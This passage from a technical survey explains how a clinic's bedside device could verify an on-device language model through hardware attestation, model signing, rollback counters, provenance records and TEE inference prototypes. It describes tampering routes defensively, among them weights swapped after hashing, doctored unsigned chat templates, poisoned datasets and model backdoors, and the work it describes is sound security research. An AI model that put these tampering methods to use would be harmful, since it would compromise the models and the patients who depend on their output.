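G: (PC in program and interrupt) → not EXEC

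PC is the address of the current instruction, and G means that the rule holds at all times. Another rule resets the flag when the challenge changes. Without it, malware could run the program once, leave the flag at 1 and answer every later challenge without running the program again.

The theorem covers an attacker who controls all software on the device. This attacker has only a negligible chance of making the verifier accept a token when the program did not run from beginning to end between the request and the answer, or accept an output different from the one the program produced. To prove this, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues first used a theorem prover to show that the hardware rules keep EXEC at 1 only after a complete, undisturbed run. They then showed that anyone who could forge a token could also break VRASED, and therefore HMAC.

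Attesting installed code cannot prove that the program finished and produced a given output, even if the program starts immediately afterwards. SMART measured a program and then jumped to its first instruction, which showed that the program had started. But malware could interrupt it permanently, a power failure could stop it, or DMA could overwrite its output. APEX attests after the run, so the token can include the result.

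Together, VRASED and APEX add 302 lookup tables, the basic logic units of a programmable chip, to the unmodified MSP430's 1,904. The program runs at its normal speed. Producing the token takes about 0.9 seconds if the program and its output fill 8 KB. In a test, adapting a fire sensor's software took about 30 extra lines of code.

A proof of execution does not show that the program is free of flaws. *Tiny-CFA* (2020), which builds on APEX, notes that APEX by default does not protect against control-flow attacks, in which an attacker exploits a flaw to make the processor execute instructions in an unintended order. Control-flow attestation can detect these attacks by recording the path the processor takes through the program. But the verifier must know which of a potentially huge number of paths are valid. The recording also takes memory. LiteHAX, which adds the least hardware of the control-flow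 attestation designs in the APEX comparison, needs 150 KB of dedicated memory, more than twice what an MSP430 can address.

### The firmware that isolates realms

The bedside device would more likely use a realm than a special flag in the processor. Realms depend on two pieces of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor and a smaller monitor that switches the processor between realms and the ordinary system. Li, Li and colleagues verified an early prototype of both in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (2022).

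The firmware has been proved to preserve the confidentiality and integrity of a realm's private memory and registers. Confidentiality means that no other software can observe changes the realm makes there, and integrity means that the realm never sees a change it did not make. The hypervisor can still take memory away from a realm, but the realm then stops instead of reading altered data, so the theorem does not guarantee that the realm keeps running.

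The proof compares the real system with an idealized machine in which every realm has its own memory and registers. At each step, the realm must obtain the same data in both, apart from data that it deliberately shares, for example to use the network. Li and colleagues emphasize that readers need to trust only the 200-line description of the ideal machine, not the much longer specification of the firmware. The full proof is about 20,600 lines long, for roughly 4,000 lines of firmware code.

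The verification found several bugs, which Arm's developers confirmed and used to improve the firmware. One let the hypervisor prepare two blocks of memory for the same address in a realm and swap them. On the clinic's device, malware in the ordinary operating system could have used this to replace part of the weights after the loader had hashed them. The theorem rules this out for the corrected firmware, so only software inside the realm, such as a compromised llama.cpp, could change the weights after the check.

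The theorem, however, covers only isolation, not the whole attestation protocol. Li and colleagues did not verify the cryptographic library that the firmware uses for attestation, or about 600 lines of start-up code. The theorem also does not show that attackers are unable to replay a token or combine tokens from different devices. Proving that requires modelling the messages between the device and the verifier and assuming that the attacker can intercept and rearrange them. The theorem does not cover side-channel or physical attacks either. Intel TDX, a comparable technology for protected virtual machines, depended at the time on microcode and firmware that Li and colleagues describe as unverified.

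A proof also applies only to the verified version of the code. Columbia Engineering's *New computing architecture protects sensitive private data* notes that researchers have to adapt the proofs whenever the firmware changes, and that the team was working on faster ways to adapt them. A paper presented at SPLASH (2023), a conference on programming languages, describes later work that used formal verification and testing during the development of the monitor's specification and prototype. Arm's product teams adopted these methods. The hospital can read the firmware's measurement from the platform token, but it would still have to find out whether that version has been verified.

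### From 8 kilobytes to 5 gigabytes

The clinic's model file is about 75,000 times as large as the memory an MSP430 can address. The definition of proof of execution also applies to a program of that size, but several assumptions behind the APEX theorem do not hold on a phone or a bedside computer.

The most serious problem is the accelerator, a separate processor for neural networks that phones often use to run models. It normally reads the weights and writes its results through DMA. APEX treats any DMA during a run as tampering, so every accelerated run would fail the check. Without this rule, malware could use DMA to change the model's intermediate results. CCA has a related limitation, because its hardware blocks outside devices from a realm's memory. Li and colleagues describe direct access for trusted devices as a future feature. In the version they verified, a realm would have to run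 the model on the ordinary processor cores, because the integrity theorem would not protect weights placed in shared memory for the accelerator.

APEX also requires a run to be uninterrupted, which is practical for reading a temperature but not for writing a note on a device that has to handle its screen and network at the same time. By contrast, when the hypervisor interrupts a realm, the verified firmware saves and restores the realm's registers, so the interruption does not let other software alter the calculation.

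The token must also cover the weights. In its basic form, the APEX token covers the program and its output, so if the weights were stored elsewhere, the genuine program could run on a doctored model and still produce a valid token. Adding the weights to the measured region would solve this, but the device would have to read all 4.9 GB again for every note. A record of the last change, as in RATA, could avoid most of this work, because the device would hash the weights once and afterwards show only that nothing had written to them. However, RATA's hardware monitors fixed physical addresses on a single-core chip without virtual memory. On a phone, the operating system decides where data sits in physical memory and can move it, so the monitor would also have to track the weights as they move.

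Finally, the inference runtime is far larger than the programs in these experiments. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that the verifier can test a program thoroughly, or even verify it formally, before requesting a run. That is reasonable to expect for a fire sensor's software but much harder for llama.cpp, which has to process complex model files and arbitrary text. A patient record crafted to exploit a flaw in the runtime could produce a false note, and the device would still return a valid proof of execution. Kiri and colleagues, who apply proof of execution to neural networks on microcontrollers, accept the same limit. If the inference code has a vulnerability, their design keeps the secure world safe but cannot guarantee a correct result.

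## How model files are signed and their origin recorded

The hospital can check the model on its bedside device only if it knows which files the publisher released. In a 2025 ICML position paper, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues argue that open models have a supply-chain problem. An attacker may replace a model with malware, or developers may train one with a vulnerable framework or on poisoned or restricted data. Some of these risks have already led to real attacks. They explore how publishers could use Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, to sign their models and prove properties of their training data.

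Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face suggests that known attacks are rare, but users have little to help them recognize a doctored copy. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on a model hub indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers trained, and that users cannot trace it back to its creator. This matters because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that uses it.

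### One signature for all the files

In April 2025 a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a library for signing models. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented the signature format as a standard that other tools can implement. The signer hashes every file of the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.

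Suppose the publisher of the clinic's model releases three files. The manifest pairs each file's path with its hash, as in this example with invented and shortened hashes:

| Path | SHA-256 hash | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|
| notes-8b-Q4_K_M.gguf | 5d0c…91fa | Weights, tokenizer, configuration and a default chat template |
| clinical-adapter.gguf | e27b…04c3 | Extra weights for clinical notes |
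| chat_template.jinja | 18f6…b7d2 | A chat template that replaces the default one |

The third column is only for the reader and is not part of the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that if a publisher signed each file separately, users could mix signed files that do not belong together. An attacker could combine the current weights with last year's adapter, and both signatures would be valid. A single signature over one large package would prevent this, but the publisher would have to hash and distribute the whole 5 GB again if the template changed. With a manifest, the publisher hashes only the changed file and signs the new list. The signing program can also hash several files at once, or split a large file into parts.

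The signature file has three layers. The innermost is an in-toto statement, which contains the manifest in a general format for signed claims about files. An envelope around it holds the signature. The outermost layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. The bundle is separate from the model, so the same method works for every file format. But someone who copies only the GGUF file leaves the signature behind.

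The bedside device's loader would verify the bundle in four steps:

1. **Check the signer.** The loader compares the signer with the one it expects. This exposes a doctored model that an attacker has signed with their own key. The library cannot choose the expected signer, and Sigstore's *model_signing*, its documentation, explains that verification therefore has no sensible default settings.
2. **Check the signature on the manifest.** This reveals any change to the list, for example if an attacker has replaced the hash of the genuine weights with that of altered ones.
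3. **Hash the files on the device.** The loader makes a new manifest from the files it finds.
4. **Compare the two manifests.** Altered weights change the hash of the GGUF file. A swapped tokenizer changes the same hash, because the GGUF file contains the tokenizer. If the publisher supplied the tokenizer as a separate file, that file's hash would change instead. An added file produces an entry that is missing from the signed list, and a deleted file leaves a signed entry without a match.

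Red Hat demonstrated the last case with one of IBM's Granite models. After signing the model and verifying it successfully, Red Hat deleted the configuration file, and verification failed with the error "Signature mismatch". The signature was unchanged, so an administrator cannot tell from the message whether someone tampered with the model or a download was incomplete. IBM's *Signature verification* warns users to make sure, before they check a Granite model, that they have not added, removed or modified any files themselves.

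The check covers only the files that the signer included. The library ignores Git files by default, and a signer can exclude others, such as a README. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses files outside the signature. It reports that deployments commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and treat chat templates and configuration files as code that anyone may change later. Signing the whole release and verifying it at inference would prevent the attack, but this is rare on open hubs. The doctored templates of Fogel and colleagues would also pass a check of these partial signatures if the template were a separate file.

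*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends checking a model immediately after download and again just before loading it into memory. It also allows a user to verify only some of the files, which saves time when a hub offers the same model in several formats. A loader that does this must pass only the verified files to the runtime, because the partial check would not detect an added adapter.

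### Keys, certificates and logins

The simplest way to sign is with a bare key. The publisher generates a key pair and gives users the public key through a channel they trust. The library supports keeping the private key in a hardware security device. The signature doesn't identify the key's owner, so users have to know this in advance.

With company certificates, an authority within the publisher's organization certifies the signing keys. The bedside device holds only the authority's root certificate, so the publisher can replace a signing key without changing anything on the device.

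Sigstore's third method is known as keyless signing, although it does use a key for a short time. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's employee or automated training process logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms the login.
2. The signing program creates a key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the login identity. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
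3. The program signs the manifest and no longer needs the private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in its transparency log.
5. The publisher distributes the bundle, which contains the certificate and a proof that the log includes the signature.

The proof relies on a Merkle tree, in which the log combines its entries' hashes in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. In simplified form, with four entries whose hashes are h1 to h4, the root is:

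root = H(H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4))

To prove that the log contains the third entry, the publisher supplies h4 and H(h1 || h2). The verifier calculates h3 itself, combines the three values and compares the result with a root that the log's operator has signed. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, or just under 1 KB.

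A verifier has to specify both the signer's identity and the login service that confirmed it. For its Granite models, IBM gives an email address and its own login service. The signer can also be an automated process, such as a particular workflow file in a GitHub project.

If a dishonest employee signs a model in the company's name, the signature appears in the public log, and the company can find it by monitoring the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the description of a later version of the library, advises signers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity and notes that Sigstore is still developing a tool for this. The log does not stop the employee from signing, and a device that already trusts the identity will accept the model until someone intervenes. Keyless signing would also not have stopped an attack like the first one on ultralytics, because the attacker used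 the project's own publishing process and so could have obtained a genuine signature.

| Method | What the device must already hold | What an attacker needs in order to sign | How to withdraw trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The publisher's public key | The private key, or use of the hardware that holds it | Replace the public key on every device |
| Company certificates | The company's root certificate | A certified signing key, or control of the authority | Revoke the certificate, or replace the root if the attacker controls the authority |
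| Keyless signing | The public keys of Sigstore's authority and log, the expected identity and the login service | Control of the login account or automated process | Stop accepting the identity, or block particular signatures |

### Verification without a network

An offline device can check all three kinds of signature if it already holds the items in the table. A bare key needs the least preparation. A company certificate is harder to judge because the device cannot check whether the company has revoked it. If the certificate has expired, the device also needs reliable evidence that the file was signed before the expiry date.

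Sigstore states that users can verify a keylessly signed model at any time after its certificate has expired. The log entry in the bundle includes the time of signing, so the device can check that the certificate was valid then without a clock of its own. However, an offline device cannot see new log entries made since the download, and it will not know if the publisher has reported a signature as fraudulent.

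The trusted keys must be in the part of the software that secure boot or attestation covers. Otherwise, malware could add its own key and sign any model. On the clinic's device, they belong in the image the realm starts from. Sigstore's tools normally fetch current keys over the network, but the library also accepts a configuration file containing them. An organization can use the same file to point its devices to a private Sigstore installation.

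To revoke a key, the hospital has to deliver a new image with a changed list of keys, if necessary on a storage device that a technician brings to the bedside. The new list changes the realm's initial measurement, so the next time a device connects, the hospital can tell from the device's evidence whether it has the new list and refuse its notes if it doesn't.

The size of the verification code also matters because all of it would become part of the bedside device's TCB. The library is written in Python and depends on eight other packages, whereas a loader that checks a bare-key signature needs little more than a hash function, a signature algorithm and code to read the bundle. The library's October 2025 release is still labeled "alpha", and IBM calls model signing an experimental feature.

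The hospital could therefore split the work. Its server would verify the publisher's keyless signature when it downloads the model, using the full library and its access to the log. The server would then sign the same manifest with the hospital's own key, and the bedside devices would check only that signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper provides for intermediaries that verify existing claims and add their own. But anyone who obtained the hospital's key could sign a model for all its devices, so the key should be kept in a hardware security device.

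### Old models with valid signatures

Suppose version 1 of the clinic's model sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names, and the publisher corrects this in version 2. Malware on the bedside device could carry out a rollback attack by replacing the new files with the old ones and their original signature. The loader would accept them, because the publisher did sign version 1 and the files are intact. Revoking the signing key would stop the attack, but the device would then also reject version 2 if the publisher had signed it with the same key.

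Firmware developers prevent rollback with version counters. The IETF's working group on Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) designed an update manifest for small devices that contains the new firmware's hash, the device type it is for and a sequence number. The publisher increases the sequence number with each release, and the signature covers it, so an attacker cannot change it. The device stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any manifest with a lower one. If the clinic's device has stored the number 2, it refuses version 1 even though the signature is valid.

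The stored number must be kept where malware cannot change it, for example in storage that only a TEE can write to. Some chips use fuses, which can change in only one direction. The device should increase the number only after the new version has started correctly. Otherwise, a faulty update would leave it with no working version, because it would reject the older one. To return to an earlier model, the publisher can release the old files again under a new, higher number.

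A counter doesn't fully protect a device that has been offline for a long time. Suppose the device has stored the number 3, the publisher has reached 5, and version 4 has a known fault. An attacker can offer version 4, and the device will accept it because 4 is higher than 3. The SUIT group's 2022 information model describes this attack and suggests giving manifests an expiry date, which requires the device to have a reliable clock.

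OMS does not yet offer the same protection. Maruseac and colleagues listed the model version among the details the working group planned to add to the format. Even with a version number in the signed data, the loader would have to keep a protected counter and compare the two. In the meantime, the hospital could deliver the signed model inside its own update manifest with a sequence number. With keyless signing, it could also set an earliest acceptable signing date, which the loader would compare with the time in the log entry. The date check would fail if the publisher signed a correction to an old version after releasing a new one.

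While the device is online, the server can also refuse notes from version 1 if the loader records the model's hash in a register. The counter mainly protects staff who read the notes on the device while it is offline.

### What the signer vouches for

A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the files are harmless or that the model works well. Google (2025) lists several ways to compromise a model, including slight changes to the weights, backdoors in its architecture and malicious code hidden in the file format. Checking the signature detects any of these if the attacker acts after the signing, but not if the attacker acts earlier.

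The Coalition for Secure AI's paper advises publishers to sign models as early as possible. If a company signs a model only at publication, an insider may already have altered it after training. The paper recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication. A hospital that receives the model could then check that both signatures cover the same files.

The paper treats every signature as a claim by an identified party. Users decide whose claims to trust, and trust a party less if one of its claims turns out to be false. This gives publishers a reason to be careful, but users can respond only after someone discovers the harm, and an unknown volunteer who uploads one doctored quantized file has little reputation to lose.

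In places the paper overstates the benefits of signing. It suggests that signing makes publishers immune to negligence claims, but a signature could just as well help an injured patient prove where a faulty model came from. It also argues that signing leaves the risk of a malicious model hub "completely eliminated", which is true only if users verify the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models, reports that checking at download is still a manual step.

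### Recording how a model was made

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim, such as an OMS signature, gives the hash of a model. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim attributes a characteristic to the model, such as a test score.

The in-toto format can express all of these claims. A statement identifies one or more files by their hashes and adds a predicate, a block of data whose type depends on the claim. in-toto also lets a project define the steps that lead to a release and who may carry out each one. A user can then check that the expected parties performed the steps in the right order.

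Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), another OpenSSF project, defines a predicate for build provenance. It records which build service produced a file, by which process and from which inputs. At SLSA's first level, a project only has to supply this record. At the second, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At the third, the service must also keep builds from interfering with one another or reaching the signing key. The user therefore relies mainly on the operator of the build service, since SLSA does not require evidence from protected hardware. A separate Sigstore project generates these records for models on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud.

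A bill of materials lists a model's components, including its datasets, the model it was derived from and its software dependencies. CycloneDX, a widely used format, has a version for machine learning and is the international standard ECMA-424. If researchers discover poisoned examples in a public dataset, the hospital can search its lists for models trained on that dataset. But a list contains whatever its author entered, and on its own it has no signature or hardware evidence. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on a software project's issue tracker, ralphbean points out that a bill of materials can also become an in-toto statement inside a Sigstore bundle. The signature would then identify the author, but the list could still be incomplete.

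The Coalition for Secure AI's paper describes three stages of maturity for organizations that adopt signing. In the first, a signature links the model's files to their creator. In the second, signatures also link the model to the models and data it was made from. In the third, structured records of the model's development and properties let organizations apply rules automatically, such as rejecting a model trained on untrusted data. The second stage would help the clinic most, because it would link the quantized file to the developer's original.

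### Provenance with evidence from hardware

If the operator of a training service can edit a provenance record before signing it, the user has to trust the operator. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, describes a design that reduces the need for this trust by running training in a TEE. In this design, a program hashes everything that enters and leaves each step, such as datasets, settings and weights, and signs the record with a key generated in the TEE. The record also includes measurements of the software that carried out the step.

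Each record also contains the hash of the records for its inputs, forming a chain from the finished model back to the original data. The records go into a modified version of Sigstore's transparency log. A verifier checks the signatures and hashes, then the evidence from the hardware, and finally the chain, as far back as its policy requires. Intel's hardware attests to the software that ran, while the verifier relies on the log's operator for the known-good values.

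In tests that adapted two existing language models, BERT and the BGE reranker, to new tasks, Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%. The paper describes this analysis as preliminary and acknowledges gaps in attestation for graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators, which perform most of the calculation for large models. Atlas also assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically or through side channels. If a dataset was poisoned before it entered the process, Atlas would record its hash correctly, but the model would still be compromised.

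Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend hardware evidence to GPUs and to more kinds of work on large language models. Their prototype uses a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, a server GPU that can attest its own firmware and configuration. The system signs a statement of what operation it performed on which inputs and with what result. For quantization, the statement covers the following property:

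quantized model = Opt(original model, tokenizer, settings)

Opt stands for one of a known set of conversion functions. The evidence contains hashes of the original model, the tokenizer, the settings, the type of conversion and the quantized model, along with the GPU's evidence. The virtual machine's measurement identifies the code that performed the conversion. Intel and NVIDIA vouch for the hardware. The verifier needs reference values for the code and models from a party it trusts.

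Similar definitions cover training, evaluation and individual answers. In an evaluation, the evidence links a model and a test dataset to the resulting score. The hospital would know that the publisher had not invented the score, but it would still have to decide whether the test is relevant to clinical notes. Evidence that a model came from a certain dataset can also be combined with evidence that the same model produced an answer, which connects the answer to the dataset.

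Large datasets may not fit into protected memory, so the program reads individual records from ordinary storage in random order, and an attacker could change a record after it is checked but before it is used. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the results in a finite field, which gives the same product whatever the order of reading. Each hash also includes the record's position in the dataset, which reveals whether an attacker has swapped two records.

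The researchers report less than 11% additional time for common operations, but some work on datasets took much longer. Calculating statistics for BookCorpus, a collection of books, took 577 minutes with the dataset in ordinary storage, compared with 332 minutes without the measurements. The difference was negligible when the dataset was in protected memory. They also modelled the protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a tool for checking security protocols, and confirmed that its guarantees hold under assumptions that exclude physical and side-channel attacks.

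The prototype runs on a server with 128 GB of protected memory and a 94 GB GPU, so the bedside device could not run it. The device wouldn't need to, because a publisher could quantize the clinic's model on such a server and release the evidence with the 5 GB file. The hospital could then check the evidence before signing the model for its devices. The prototype was tested on quantizing Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the size the clinic uses.

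### One chain from training data to output

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single format for linking the stages of a model's life. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, which has not adopted it as a standard. The first version expired on 2 October 2026, but Liu and Tsai cite a second version from August.

The draft defines five signed records, for the training data, the weights, an optional quantization step, the deployment and each output. Each contains a hash of the record before it. The training data record contains the root of a Merkle tree over all documents, so the developer can later prove that a document was in the dataset without revealing the others. The quantization record contains hashes of the original weights, the new file and the conversion tool. It also gives the size of the rounding errors in each layer, because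 unusually large errors could indicate tampering. The output record contains hashes of the request, the answer and the model's weights.

The organizations that issue the records vouch for them. The training record may contain a field stating that all documents are properly licensed, but the draft doesn't require the developer to prove this. Only the deployment record contains evidence from hardware, and the draft's procedure for checking the full chain doesn't examine it. The procedure therefore confirms only that the provider signed every record and that the hashes match. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who obtained the provider's root key could forge the whole chain.

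The design is also intended for online services. The signature arrives with the answer over the network, and the user downloads the provider's current keys to check it. The bedside device could produce such records offline, but it would have to keep a signing key in protected hardware, and the hospital would need the matching certificate from the deployment record. The draft recommends accepting only outputs signed within the last 300 seconds, which would exclude notes the device wrote during a network failure.

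*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), another individual IETF draft, adds claims about the integrity of a model's parameters and the origin of its training data to the Entity Attestation Token, the IETF's general format for attestation evidence. Such a token would have a field for the model, which Android's certificates and Arm's realm tokens lack. The field's usefulness would depend on where its contents come from. The protected loader could measure the weights by hashing them in memory, but a statement about the training data would still have to come from the publisher's signed records.

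## Prototypes that run inference inside protected hardware

A loader on the bedside device can reject a model file with an invalid signature. But if llama.cpp keeps the weights of an accepted file in ordinary memory, malware that controls the operating system can still change them after the check. Four research prototypes published in 2026 address this by running inference in memory that the operating system cannot read or change. Three were designed mainly to stop a device's owner from copying a valuable model.

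### Fitting a language model into TrustZone

Device makers mostly use TrustZone's secure world for small services such as authentication and copy protection. Linaro, which develops open-source software for Arm chips, describes the secure world as a single, statically partitioned domain that typically belongs to the platform vendor. Ordinary programs cannot use its fixed share of memory even when it is idle, so running the clinic's model there would permanently reserve about 5 GB of the bedside device's 8 GB.

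*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the secure memory only when the model needs it. The prototype runs llama.cpp as a trusted application, a program that runs in the secure world under that world's own small operating system. The device is an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with a Rockchip processor and 16 GB of memory. The largest of the four models tested was Llama 3 8B at 8 bits per weight, which takes up 7.9 GB.

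Enlarging secure memory is slow because the TrustZone hardware can protect only eight regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. On a device that has been running for a while, free memory is scattered in small pieces, so Linux has to move other programs' data to make room, which takes up to 4.2 seconds for 8 GB. The device must also start llama.cpp, read the model from storage and decrypt it. In total, it takes 11.6 seconds before the device can start processing the prompt.

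TZ-LLM relies on the fact that a language model uses its weights in the same order every time, layer by layer. It loads them in portions, and each portion goes through these steps:

1. Linux frees a block of memory next to the blocks that the secure world already holds. The secure operating system checks that the block really is adjacent.
2. Linux reads the next encrypted portion of the model into the block, which is still ordinary memory.
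3. The secure operating system extends the protected region to cover the block.
4. The trusted application decrypts the weights, and llama.cpp can calculate with them.

TZ-LLM loads later portions of the model while it computes with earlier ones. After completing the answer, it releases memory only as other programs need it, starting from the end of its memory region. The rest of the region stays contiguous and still holds the first layers, so the next prompt can start without waiting. TZ-LLM works less well for models that use only some of their weights for each prompt, because it loads all of them.

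The board's neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural networks, processes a prompt for Llama 3 8B 12.5 times as fast as the ordinary processor cores. However, it normally belongs to the normal world, and its driver has about 60,000 lines of code and depends on large parts of Linux. Wang and colleagues left scheduling and power management in this driver. For the secure world, they wrote a second driver of about 1,000 lines that only launches protected jobs. Before each job, the small driver blocks the normal world's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. If the NPU got access to the memory first, a job that malware had started earlier could copy out the weights.

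### What TZ-LLM costs and what it proves

The paper's headline figures compare TZ-LLM with an unoptimized TEE version, which reloads the model for every request and runs it on the CPU cores. On three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM shortens the time to the first token (a unit of text that a model reads and writes) by 76.1% to 90.9%, and then generates text 0.9% to 23.2% faster. Most of the gain at the start comes from the NPU, which the unoptimized version does not use, so these figures do not show how much protection slows inference.

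When both systems load the weights from storage for each request, TZ-LLM takes 5.2% to 28.3% longer than unprotected llama.cpp to produce the first token and generates text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. In a separate test with 128-token prompts, the first token took 22.2% to 55.3% longer, because neither reading the file nor the NPU's calculations took long enough to cover the time needed for decryption and memory allocation. The reported overhead on short chat messages is 2.5 to 3.7 times when the unprotected version keeps all weights in memory, although TZ-LLM can reduce it by keeping part of the model in secure memory between requests.

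The model file arrives encrypted, and its key is encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects. The secure operating system gives the model key only to the trusted application that runs llama.cpp. Checksums reveal whether Linux has returned altered data. Wang and colleagues assume that the secure operating system, llama.cpp and the small NPU driver are free of exploitable flaws, and rely on secure boot to ensure that the device starts the right versions. Linux can still observe how large the blocks of weights are and how long each NPU job takes, which may reveal the model's structure but not its weights.

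These measures would prevent malware on the bedside device from reading or replacing the weights. But the hospital's server would receive no evidence of this protection, because TZ-LLM does not provide attestation to systems outside the device. A developer could extend it so that the secure world signs the model's checksum together with each note. The trusted application would have to do the signing, because the finished note passes through Linux on its way to the network.

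### A realm for each owner

All trusted applications share one secure world, but CCA can give each program its own realm. AgenTEE, by Abdollahi and colleagues, uses separate realms to run an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans tasks and calls other services. The agent's code, the inference engine with its model, and the third-party applications each run in a separate realm because they may belong to companies that do not trust one another. Each owner checks its realm's attestation token before sending its secret part. The realms also attest to one another before exchanging data through shared memory that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read.

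Every owner has to trust the CCA hardware and firmware, but no longer has to trust the hypervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues estimate that the Realm Management Monitor has 27,000 lines of code and the hypervisor has 300,000. Li and colleagues verified a much smaller, early version of the firmware, so their proof does not automatically cover AgenTEE's version.

Abdollahi and colleagues protect the owners' code and models from the device, but they assume that the user trusts the device's ordinary operating system, which passes requests to the agent. This assumption does not suit the clinic, because malware on a bedside device could pass a falsified blood pressure to a genuine model in the realm. The hospital would need the realm to obtain the patient's data over its own encrypted connection and to sign the note before the operating system handles it.

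The reported overhead of less than 5.15% comes from a test with two agents and two small language models, of 437 MB and 773 MB. Abdollahi and colleagues took the median of nine queries. For the chatbot with the larger model, a query took 278 seconds when agent and model ran as ordinary Linux processes, 285 seconds in ordinary virtual machines and 290 seconds in realms, so more than half of the extra time came from using virtual machines. The 5.15% covers the whole query, measured from the agent. For inference alone, the overhead reached 6.57% in one case.

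These figures describe queries to a model that is already in the realm. Loading the model may add far more overhead. *From Pixels To Agents* (Ozkan and Jeong, 2026), a presentation by two engineers at Samsung Research, reports an overhead of up to 10% for inference in a confidential virtual machine but up to 90% for loading the model. Loading has a high overhead because the hypervisor and the Realm Management Monitor must exchange many calls to move the model into protected memory. Assigning the memory when the device sets up the realm reduced this overhead by 80%. This method requires a single model of known size, which the clinic has.

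### Whether CCA hardware has arrived

Abdollahi and colleagues measured AgenTEE on a Radxa Rock 5B, an inexpensive development board, using OpenCCA, an open-source substitute for the CCA hardware the board lacks. They point out that the board can only approximate the speed of future CCA chips. Because the test did not use a real CCA chip, it also cannot show that the isolation on such chips would hold.

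Since then, CCA has begun to appear in data centres. Microsoft's second self-designed server processor, the Cobalt 200, includes CCA functions, according to heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200*. Microsoft's *New Azure Cobalt 200 VMs deliver 50% performance improvement* (2026) announced an early preview of virtual machines on the chip, but this does not mean that customers can start realms on them. For NVIDIA's Vera, also a server processor, ianm-nv's pull request *Add ARM CCA host support* (2026) adds the necessary functions to NVIDIA's version of Linux. The standard Linux kernel was not ready in May 2026, when developers were still submitting patches to let its hypervisor manage realms, then in their fourteenth version (Linux kernel mailing list, *arm64*).

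None of these prototypes shows CCA running in a phone or a bedside computer. In June 2026, Ozkan and Jeong were still using QEMU, which emulates hardware in software. Timings from an emulator are weak evidence of a real chip's speed, so the 10% and 90% figures are better read as a sign of where the delays occur.

### A third environment on a microcontroller

Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI, their design for microcontrollers, on the NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q, a development board with 192 KB of working memory for the normal world and 64 KB for the secure world. Their small image-recognition network takes up 76 KB, so it would not fit in the secure world.

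VECODI instead runs inference in ordinary memory that the secure world closes off for the purpose. On this type of chip, the secure world can change which memory counts as secure while the device is running. Kiri and colleagues call the resulting environment Shangri-La. The normal world cannot interfere with it, and it has no access to the secure world. Inference proceeds as follows:

1. **Provisioning.** The publisher installs the inference code and the model in the normal world's memory. The secure world stores a hash that identifies both, along with the publisher's public key and the key for any encrypted part of the model.
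2. **Creation.** The secure world calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one. It marks the code and the model as secure, so that the normal world can no longer read or change them, and decrypts the encrypted part.
3. **Execution.** An authorized user sends a signed request with a counter. The secure world checks it, switches off interrupts, marks the code and the model as non-secure again and starts the code.
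4. **Proof.** When the code has finished, the secure world erases its temporary data and marks the memory as secure once more. It then signs the result.

Although step 3 removes the secure mark, no other program can run until inference ends, because the chip has only one processor core and interrupts are off. Kiri and colleagues also assume a DMA controller that enforces access rules. Removing the mark lets the inference code run without the secure world's privileges, so a flaw in it cannot expose the attestation key.

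In the published pseudocode for creation, the secure world calculates the hash before it marks the memory as secure. Unless an implementation prevents changes to the memory between these two steps, malware could replace the model after the check.

The signature covers the code, the counter, an identifier for the model, the input parameters, the output and the publisher's key. The counter shows that the result is new if the verifier knows the current value, for example from the publisher. The publisher can also limit the number of runs, which makes it harder to reconstruct the model by querying it many times. In Kiri and colleagues' demonstration, the protected code reads images directly from a camera, so malware cannot substitute another image. The verifier does not need to see the image.

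Running the network took 1,161.76 milliseconds, compared with 1,160.93 milliseconds in the normal world without protection, a reported overhead of 0.07%. Signing the proof took another 230.38 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues leave this out of the overhead because a design that ran everything in the secure world would also have to sign its results. VECODI is about 20% slower than a device that signs nothing. Creating the environment took 77 milliseconds, but the device can do this once and then run the network many times.

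Kiri and colleagues support the design with a written security argument and a few tests, in which the board blocked attempts to read the protected model and rejected replayed requests. They have not formally verified the design, although the secure-world code is small enough that doing so is realistic.

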